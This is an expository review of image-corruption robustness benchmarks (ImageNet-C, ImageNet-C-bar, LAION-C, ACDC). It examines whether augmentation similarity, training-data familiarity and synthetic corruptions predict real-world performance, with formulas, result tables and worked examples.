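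Researchers usually add altered copies of their photographs to the training set, a practice called data augmentation. To keep the test fair, they leave out the corruptions used in the benchmark. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that this precaution can fail. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, each with a single type of edit, and tested them all on motion blur, which was not one of the edits. Networks trained with shifted, slanted or rotated copies made clearly fewer errors than one trained on clean pictures, while colour edits didn't help. The training program overlaid several edited copies of a picture, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks blurred.

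A team can obey the ban on training with the test corruptions and still train on something close to motion blur, perhaps without noticing. A public list makes this more likely over time, because methods whose augmentations happen to resemble the listed corruptions get better scores, and other teams then copy them.

### A distance between edits and corruptions

Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how closely an edit resembles a corruption. They fed pictures to a network trained with only basic augmentation and read off its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it makes its final choice. Write φ(*x*) for this list. For a transformation *t*, they calculated

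$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\big[\varphi(t(x))-\varphi(x)\big]$$

where *S* is a random sample of training pictures, 100 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Subtracting the clean picture's features largely cancels what the picture shows, such as a frog or a truck, and leaves the effect of the transformation. Two transformations count as similar if their values of *f* are close, even if their algorithms have nothing in common.

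An augmentation method can produce thousands of different edits, and comparing their average with a corruption would be misleading. Suppose *f* had only two numbers, with motion blur at (4, 0) and impulse noise at (0, 4). A method that adds noise to 99 pictures in 100 and blur to the remaining one has its average at (0.04, 3.96). That is 5.6 away from blur, although one of its edits is exactly blur. Mintun and colleagues therefore measured the distance to the nearest edit in a large random sample *A*, and called it the minimal sample distance (MSD):

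$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

Here *c* runs over random versions of the corruption. To check this choice, they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. As the share of impulse noise fell, the distance between averages grew steadily, but the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. Networks apparently need only a few examples of a corruption to learn to handle it.

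For the main experiment, they trained networks on every subset of nine ordinary edits (five geometric and four colour), which gave 512 augmentation schemes. They compared each scheme's MSD with its error on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Spearman's rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise. The correlation was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

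This correlation could have another cause, since schemes with more types of edit are likely to come closer to any given corruption and might also train better networks for some unrelated reason. In a further experiment that addresses this, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 random edits from AugMix, a popular method that blends chains of simple edits, and ranked them by closeness to CIFAR-10-C's corruptions. Training on about 100 of the closest edits was enough to beat the full method, though never by much more than 1 percentage point. Training on the most distant edits raised error by about 5 points. Only the selection of edits differed, so resemblance to the corruptions probably lowers error in itself.

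### Ten dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance explains part of the success on ImageNet-C, that success should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a test with such corruptions, called ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators they found online, used ten strengths of each, and kept the images recognizable to people.

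To find corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, the researchers first matched difficulty. Heavier distortion usually moves a picture's features farther, so choosing by distance alone would have selected the strongest settings. Each candidate set had ten corruptions at five strengths, and qualified only if an ordinary network's average error on it was within 1% of the same network's error on ImageNet-C. From 100,000 qualifying sets, they calculated how much each corruption added to the distance from its nearest neighbours in ImageNet-C. They repeated the procedure five times and kept the ten corruptions that added most. These include checkerboards, plasma noise, concentric waves, sparkles and the rippling light patterns at the bottom of a swimming pool.

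They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed on the new corruptions. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 networks:

| Error, % | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
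| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method's improvement is smaller on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of a picture, ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C but is 4 points worse on ImageNet-C-bar, where its improvement is only an eighth as large. ANT, which trains on noise chosen to be difficult for the network, falls behind AugMix. The two DeepAugment entries still rank highest. The exact improvements for DeepAugment and ANT are less certain because other teams trained those networks with different settings.

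The new corruptions are unlikely to be harder in general for any network that is better than the ordinary one. Mintun and colleagues tested this with five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and two did slightly worse. Two of the five, EfficientNet-B0 with and without Noisy Student training, also repeat the main pattern. Noisy Student, which includes data augmentation, lowered the error by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar.

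ImageNet-C-bar does have some similarity to ImageNet-C, though. One of its corruptions, blue noise, scatters dark pixels over the picture, and Mintun and colleagues admit that it is conceptually close to impulse noise and may be a failure of their measure. Blue noise accounts for about three quarters of Patch Gaussian's remaining improvement. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment perform about the same as ordinary training. On one of the two sparkle corruptions, no method lowered the ordinary network's 76.7% error by more than 2.4 points. The new set is also a hand-made list, and a slightly different choice of corruptions would have given different results.

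Mintun and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat corruptions as data. ImageNet-C tests only 15 types of corruption, and some augmentation methods use about ten edits, so a method can fit the test by accident. Machine learning researchers usually guard against this by developing a method on one part of the data and testing it on another. For corruptions, the two parts would have to look different. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and Gaussian blur, are too similar to the test corruptions to be used for development.

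### Three kinds of evidence about LAION

The edits used in augmentation are known, but nobody has a list of everything in a web-scale collection such as LAION. Li and colleagues, who designed LAION-C, argue that models trained on such collections have already seen ImageNet-C's types of corruption. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and pixelated pictures.

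A handful of examples doesn't show how common such pictures are, but Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that they needn't be common. If one picture in 10,000 were blurred, a collection of 400 million would contain 40,000 blurred pictures. The larger gap is that Li and colleagues don't describe a similar search for their own distortions. People sell photo mosaics as posters, and a public program for glitching pictures inspired the code for the Glitched distortion. A search for "photo mosaic" or "glitch art" might well have found matches in LAION too.

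Li and colleagues also cite accuracy as evidence. Models reach a high plateau on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C vary much more and are often far lower. Li and colleagues reason that models may be familiar with a test they solve almost perfectly and are probably less familiar with a much harder one. This is weak evidence, because they had dropped the distortions that models handled well and tuned the top levels until people or a ViT-B could only guess. LAION-C would therefore be hard whatever LAION contained. A wide enough blur would also make every model fail, however many blurred pictures it had been trained on. Their reasoning would also imply that Luminance Checkerboard is familiar, since one model averaged 98.6% on it.

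The improvement from fine-tuning is better evidence of unfamiliarity. Fine-tuning raised a model's average accuracy on Vertical Lines from 51.2% to 93.6%, so this distortion had probably been unfamiliar to the model. On Luminance Checkerboard, the same training added less than 10 points. Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on their own distortions. Repeating the experiment with ImageNet-C would help show whether web-trained models are already familiar with blur and noise, in which case fine-tuning should add little.

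Finally, Li and colleagues compared the collections with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure that researchers commonly use to compare generated pictures with real ones. A network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two collections:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

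With features from a CLIP-trained ViT-B, the distance to LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. The larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that LAION-C's distortions are of a newer kind. If a stronger version of the same blur moves the mean features twice as far from LAION's, the first term of the formula quadruples. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching difficulty, but Li and colleagues didn't.

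The figure of 40 is also hard to interpret without the distance between LAION and clean ImageNet photographs. LAION contains adverts, product shots and screenshots as well as photographs, so clean ImageNet would be some distance from it too. Corruption would have added little if that distance were 35, but a lot if it were 10.

A more basic objection is that FID compares whole collections, much like the distance between averages that Mintun and colleagues rejected. LAION is so broad that its mean can be far from a photograph of a foggy harbour even if it contains thousands of such photographs, and a model would learn from those.

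Unfamiliarity depends on how a model was trained as well as on which pictures it saw. The EVA and BEiT models, for example, learned to fill in hidden patches. In Li and colleagues' detailed table, the two models from each family score between 35% and 53% on Stickers, while none of the other 12 image classifiers scores above 25%. In Mintun and colleagues' terms, hiding patches is an augmentation that resembles the test. The pattern doesn't hold for the doubtful Geometric Shapes scores, where the BEiT models do very badly, but EVA's lead on Stickers may come partly from practice with hidden patches.

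### Taking the similar pictures away

The most direct test of familiarity is to remove similar pictures from the training data and train the model again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for changes of style in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing their features in a CLIP model. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's categories, had near-duplicates in LAION, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly labelled 35% of the drawings that had no close match in LAION, and up to 69% of those with duplicates.

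For each test picture, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that, so the rest of LAION was no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet is. A new CLIP model trained on the remaining pictures lost accuracy on some test sets, but its overall performance stayed high. They concluded that close matches alone can't explain CLIP's success.

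*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, casts doubt on how much this pruning removed. They built classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions such as drawings, and found that the pruned training sets still contained many renditions, so CLIP could have learned about drawings in general from those. The researchers conclude that earlier scores on unfamiliar styles are probably inflated. For a cleaner test, they made two subsets of LAION, LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition, so that a model can be trained on only one style and tested on the other.

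Neither project tested blur, noise or compression, and no comparable audit of corruptions in web data seems to exist. Such an audit would be harder, because the nearest match to a blurred terrier in CLIP's features may be a sharp terrier, so deleting near neighbours could leave most of the blurred pictures in place. Mintun and colleagues' subtraction removes the content of a picture, but it needs the clean original, which isn't available for a blurred photograph from the web. Researchers would probably have to train a detector for each corruption, as the follow-up did for renditions, and delete every image the detectors flagged.

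Models trained only on computer-generated pictures provide some indirect evidence. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on ten corruptions, five from ImageNet-C and five that take depth into account, and measured how much of its accuracy on undistorted images each model kept.

| Model | Training pictures | Clean accuracy kept, % |
|---|---|---|
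| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 42.6 |
| CLIP | 400 million from the web | 66.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million from ImageNet | 66.1 |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million from ImageNet | 69.7 |
| DeiT | 1.2 million from ImageNet | 83.8 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 83.9 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the gap between CLIP and SynCLIP to corruptions that real photographs contain and generated ones lack. That is plausible, but generated pictures differ from photographs in other ways too. The rest of the table counts against the idea that web-scale training gives a special advantage. CLIP keeps barely more of its accuracy under corruption than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone, and DeiT, trained on 1.2 million pictures, practically matches DINOv2. Training methods differ across these models, so the comparison is rough. Still, training on web images doesn't seem to be enough to make a model robust to ImageNet-C's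 corruptions, and a model trained only on ImageNet can be robust to them.

Singh and colleagues also compared classifiers trained on 16 million pictures generated from different kinds of text prompt. With detailed captions as prompts, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 60% and kept 44% of it on ImageNet-C's corruptions. With CLIP's standard phrases, it had a lower clean accuracy of 55% but kept 54% of it. They attribute the better retention to more varied pictures. However, CLIP's published list of phrases includes "a blurry photo of" and "a pixelated photo of", so the classifier may have seen similar corruptions in training. Repeating the comparison without those phrases could test this.

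### Strange or realistic?

Li and colleagues think that models trained on the web have probably met every realistic corruption, so a test of unfamiliar damage has to be artificial. They offer LAION-C as a "proxy for unseen challenges". This defence is reasonable, since nobody can collect images of a problem that hasn't been foreseen, and another set of blurred images would do little to test how a model handles unfamiliar distortions.

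The defence assumes that handling unfamiliar images is largely one general ability, and the evidence for that is mixed. Patch Gaussian's improvement almost vanished on dissimilar corruptions, which suggests that robustness is a collection of separate skills. AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their improvement, so some of the robustness they produce is general. An average over six very different distortions is therefore a better guide to performance on unforeseen ones than a result on any single distortion. But a model that copes with mosaics and stickers could still fail on images taken through a wet windscreen in low sun.

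A corruption can be both realistic and unfamiliar. The CIFAR-10 version of Mintun and colleagues' new benchmark includes transverse chromatic aberration, a lens fault that puts coloured fringes around objects. AugMix lowered the error on this corruption from 42.9% to 19.2%, while Patch Gaussian raised it to 59.5%. So a realistic fault exposed a weakness that the noise corruptions had hidden. Such faults are harder to find for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, though a specialised camera or a new type of sensor may produce some that rarely appear online. Mintun and colleagues recommend searching for transformations that resemble real degradation. Designers could look for corruptions that are far from the training pictures and close to pictures from the intended use, and Mintun and colleagues' distance measure could help with both.

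Any unfamiliar distortion becomes less useful once it is public. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but someone could still invent an augmentation that resembles its distortions. Keeping the distortions secret would protect their novelty, but outsiders couldn't check whether the pictures are readable and the labels still correct. Organisers could compromise by testing models on a secret set for a year, then publishing it and replacing it with another.

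## Do scores on artificial corruptions predict performance on real degraded images?

A corruption benchmark takes little work to build because its photographs already have labels. Testing a model in real fog means waiting for fog, taking pictures and labeling them. If scores on artificial fog predicted scores on real fog, most teams could skip that work. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether such predictions hold, partly because they have meant different things by "real" and "predict".

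### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

The main sceptical study is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, in which Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. They first had to separate robustness from general ability. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on new photographs, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the new photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

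Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness, a model's accuracy on the new photographs beyond what its clean accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here acc<sub>1</sub> is clean accuracy, acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the new photographs, and β is the prediction. To find β, they took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness, converted both accuracies to log-odds and fitted a straight line:

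$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a+b\log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

If the line predicts 68% for a model with 80% clean accuracy and 80% for one with 90%, the first model in the example has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4.

They then compared robustness to corruptions, averaged over many types, with effective robustness on four sets of unmodified images. These are the correlations across the models that had special training or extra data:

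| Test set | Contents | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions, settings and views | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Video frames | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust | Frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 |

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic changes is at most weakly predictive of robustness to natural ones. On ImageNetV2, however, clean accuracy accounted for nearly all the differences between ordinary models, and even the best of the highly accurate models scored only about 2 points above what its clean accuracy predicted. When the true differences in robustness are this small, random error matters more and lowers the correlation between synthetic and natural robustness.

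More importantly, nobody chose these four sets for their blur, noise or bad weather. A photograph of a chair lying on its side can be sharp, so there is no obvious reason a model that copes with blur should recognise the chair. The low correlation on ObjectNet is good evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of robustness in general, but we can learn little from it about whether the score predicts performance on photographs taken in real fog.

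The video results bear more directly on the question because video frames often contain motion blur and compression damage. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy on the YouTube frames by 6.3 points, and training on Gaussian noise raised it by 4.0. These gains did not carry over consistently to the other sets. Perhaps corruption training helps when the real images have similar damage, but Taori and colleagues did not explain the video correlations.

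### A thousand blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replied with a more direct test. They searched Flickr for the names of ImageNet classes together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They then compared ten networks' errors on these photographs with their errors on ImageNet-C's four blurs. Seven of the ten are shown here:

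| Error, % | Clean photographs | ImageNet-C blurs | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |
| ResNet-50 with pretraining on more pictures | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-50 with both | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

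DeepAugment, which the same paper introduced, makes training pictures by passing photographs through an image-processing network while distorting the network's internal calculations. Adversarial training uses pictures altered to cause errors in the model being trained.

The ten networks rank similarly on synthetic and real blur, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.94. Everything that helped with ImageNet-C also helped with the real photographs, and Hendrycks and colleagues called their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

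Clean accuracy can't explain this agreement. The network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment does slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 on clean photographs but 7 points better on real blur. If we predict each network's error on artificial and real blur from its clean error, the residuals of the two predictions have a correlation of about 0.97, with or without the adversarially trained network. So for blur, at least, the benchmark measures something beyond general ability that also matters in real photographs.

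The improvements were much smaller on real blur. AugMix and DeepAugment together removed 20 points of error on the artificial blurs but only 7 on the real ones, or 35% as much. On real blur, AugMix alone kept 39% of its improvement and DeepAugment alone kept 45%, whereas the larger network and the one with more pretraining each kept almost two thirds. These percentages are rough because, if one network is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the photographs, the difference in their error rates has a standard error of 1.4 points.

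Mintun and colleagues' results on unfamiliar corruptions suggest that the augmentations partly resemble ImageNet-C's blurs, which could still explain the pattern. The improvements may also be smaller because the objects in some of the Flickr photographs are unrecognisable, which would limit what any method could gain. The paper's short description of the set does not mention any check that people could recognise the objects.

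Hendrycks and colleagues also tested networks on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of objects. AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered ResNet-50's error there from 63.9% to 53.2%. But augmentation hardly helped networks trained to classify North American shopfronts and tested on French ones. The ordinary network's error was 56.7%, and the augmented networks' errors ranged from 55.4% to 59.3%. The researchers suggest that augmentation helps with changes in texture and fine detail, but not with changes in what buildings look like.

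This removes much of the disagreement between the two teams. Taori and colleagues themselves found that combining AugMix and DeepAugment gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Corruption scores seem to predict performance on some natural changes, including real blur, but not on others.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

A different list of corruptions might better predict accuracy under natural changes. Laugros and colleagues tested this with the 40 corruptions they had sorted into six groups by overlap. They built thousands of benchmarks by choosing how many groups to use and drawing corruptions from them at random. For each benchmark, they correlated the accuracy losses of 21 models with the same models' losses on five natural test sets.

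| Benchmark | Mean correlation with the natural sets |
|---|---|
| 6 corruptions from two groups | 0.668 |
| 6 corruptions from three groups | 0.694 |
| 6 corruptions, one from each group | 0.716 |
| 12 corruptions, two from each group | 0.740 |
| 18 corruptions, three from each group | 0.748 |

Variety, size and balance all helped. When Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in the 12-corruption benchmarks until seven came from a single group, the mean correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680. The mean correlations for ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of slightly altered image sequences, were between 0.65 and 0.70.

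The trend across these recipes is consistent, but the advantage over ImageNet-C is less certain. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.1, and the paper doesn't test the difference between benchmarks. The natural sets also included both ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, as well as ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. None of the five consisted of photographs degraded by weather or a camera fault, so a designer who wants to predict performance in fog can't assume the same recipe would work.

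ImageNetV2 was an exception to the main result. The balanced 18-corruption benchmarks had a correlation of 0.785 with it, while the two older benchmarks had correlations of 0.86 and 0.92. All three figures are far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues reported for the same photographs. The two studies used different models, corruptions and measures of robustness. Laugros and colleagues used the loss of accuracy without correcting for clean accuracy.

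The plain loss of accuracy favours weak models, which have less accuracy to lose. Laugros and colleagues recognise that the models they compare need similar clean accuracy and say that theirs have it, but their list includes a small ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with adversarial training of the same strength mislabelled almost twice as many clean photographs as an ordinary ResNet-50. Differences in clean accuracy may therefore explain some of the correlation.

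### Street scenes in real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene. For the artificial test, they applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to Cityscapes pictures at severity level 3. For the real test, they used the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC), which has photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

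The paper doesn't state how many networks the correlations cover. One table lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) for Cityscapes, and the team ran some of them at two image sizes. The score was the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Artificial test | Real test | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
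| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions don't include rain, so there is no coefficient for it. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones when comparing networks. They write that the community need not "go into the wild" to capture images with real corruptions, but they also say that individual synthetic corruptions, such as fog and brightness, can fail as proxies.

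These correlations are quite uncertain. If the 26 combinations were independent, the 95% range would be about 0.53 to 0.89 for the overall correlation, and from just below zero to 0.65 for fog. Many of the networks are different sizes of the same design, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures brighter, so it is an odd match for night, which makes them darker. The low correlation shows that resistance to one doesn't predict resistance to the other, but a corruption that darkens pictures and adds noise might have predicted resistance to night much better.

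The fog result is more damaging because the artificial and real conditions are supposed to match. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance, which may be why it predicts performance in real fog so poorly. Performance in real fog correlated more strongly with performance on artificial frost than on artificial fog. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and real fog may affect a network in similar ways. It's also possible that networks that cope with any strong disturbance do well on both.

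Correlating all 15 corruptions with all four real conditions would help decide between these explanations. If artificial snow predicts performance at night as well as it does in real snow, the correlation of 0.867 reflects the models' general ability more than the realism of the artificial snow. Agnihotri and colleagues note that artificial and real snow look different to people.

### How a shared cause produces a correlation

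Better networks tend to do better on everything, and this alone can make an artificial test agree with a real one. Consider four invented networks tested in artificial and real fog:

| Accuracy, % | Clean | Artificial fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 32 |
| B | 60 | 38 | 28 |
| C | 80 | 62 | 48 |
| D | 80 | 58 | 52 |

Scores in artificial fog and real fog have a correlation of 0.96. But when two networks have the same clean accuracy, the one that scores higher in artificial fog does not always score higher in real fog. Network A beats B in both, while C beats D in artificial fog but loses to it in real fog.

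Networks with 60% clean accuracy average 40% in artificial fog and 30% in real fog, and those with 80% average 60% and 50%. Subtracting these averages gives the following effective robustness:

| Effective robustness, points | Artificial fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 |
| B | −2 | −2 |
| C | +2 | −2 |
| D | −2 | +2 |

The correlation is now zero. The artificial test told a buyer nothing that she couldn't have learned from clean photographs.

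Agnihotri and colleagues don't report this check, so their 0.759 could reflect any mixture of shared general ability and specific resistance to bad weather. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger study from the same research group, gives some reason for concern because it found that clean performance correlated with performance under the most damaging corruption across 76 segmentation models. The paper describes this as "some correlation" in one place and "strong" in another. It also repeats the ACDC comparison as evidence that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

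The type of network may be a second shared cause. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that segmentation models with transformer backbones withstand corruption significantly better than those with convolutional ones. If they also do better in real bad weather, the two groups will form two clusters on a graph of artificial against real scores. The correlation across all the models can then be high even if the artificial scores are useless for choosing between two transformers.

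One result in the ACDC comparison suggests that clean performance isn't the whole explanation. Brightness is a mild corruption, at least for ImageNet classifiers, so a network's score under it should be close to its clean score. If clean performance predicted everything, brightness scores should also have correlated strongly with performance at night, but the correlation was only 0.270. This argument is indirect. Anyone with the clean scores could test the point more directly by calculating effective robustness for the same networks.

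### The right order and the wrong error

Agnihotri and colleagues chose level 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, and they list the lack of other levels as a limitation. A correlation at one level can't show that levels 1 to 5 correspond to increasingly thick real fog, or that networks keep the same ranking as the fog thickens. Two camouflaged-object models swapped ranks between clean photographs and heavy motion blur, and street-scene networks could do the same. Checking all five levels would require real photographs, each with a measured visibility.

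Even a perfect correlation between artificial and real scores doesn't show how accurate a network will be on real images. Suppose three networks score 70%, 65% and 60% in artificial fog and 40%, 38% and 36% in real fog. The correlation is exactly 1, since each real score is 12 plus 0.4 times the artificial one. The benchmark ranks the networks correctly, but a company that chose the best one and expected 70% accuracy on the road would get 40%. It might also have paid a lot for a 10-point advantage over the worst network that shrinks to 4 points in real fog.

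The blurry photographs from Flickr allow a test of this with real numbers. Leaving out the adversarially trained network, a straight line fits the other nine well:

$$\text{real blur error}\approx 36.6+0.32\times\text{artificial blur error}$$

The line fits all nine networks used to compute it to within about 1 point. For the adversarially trained network, which had 74% error on the artificial blurs, it predicts about 61% error on real blur. The actual error was 71.6%, about 11 points higher, although both tests ranked this network last. The nine networks have similar clean accuracy and this one's is much lower, so the relation that held for them didn't extend to it.

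An engineer could use artificial blur to choose among several similar networks, then measure the chosen network's error on real photographs. For a classifier, 400 labelled photographs can be enough for this measurement if they represent the conditions in which she will use it. An accuracy near 50% would then have a standard error of 2.5 points, which is small enough to tell 40% from 70%.
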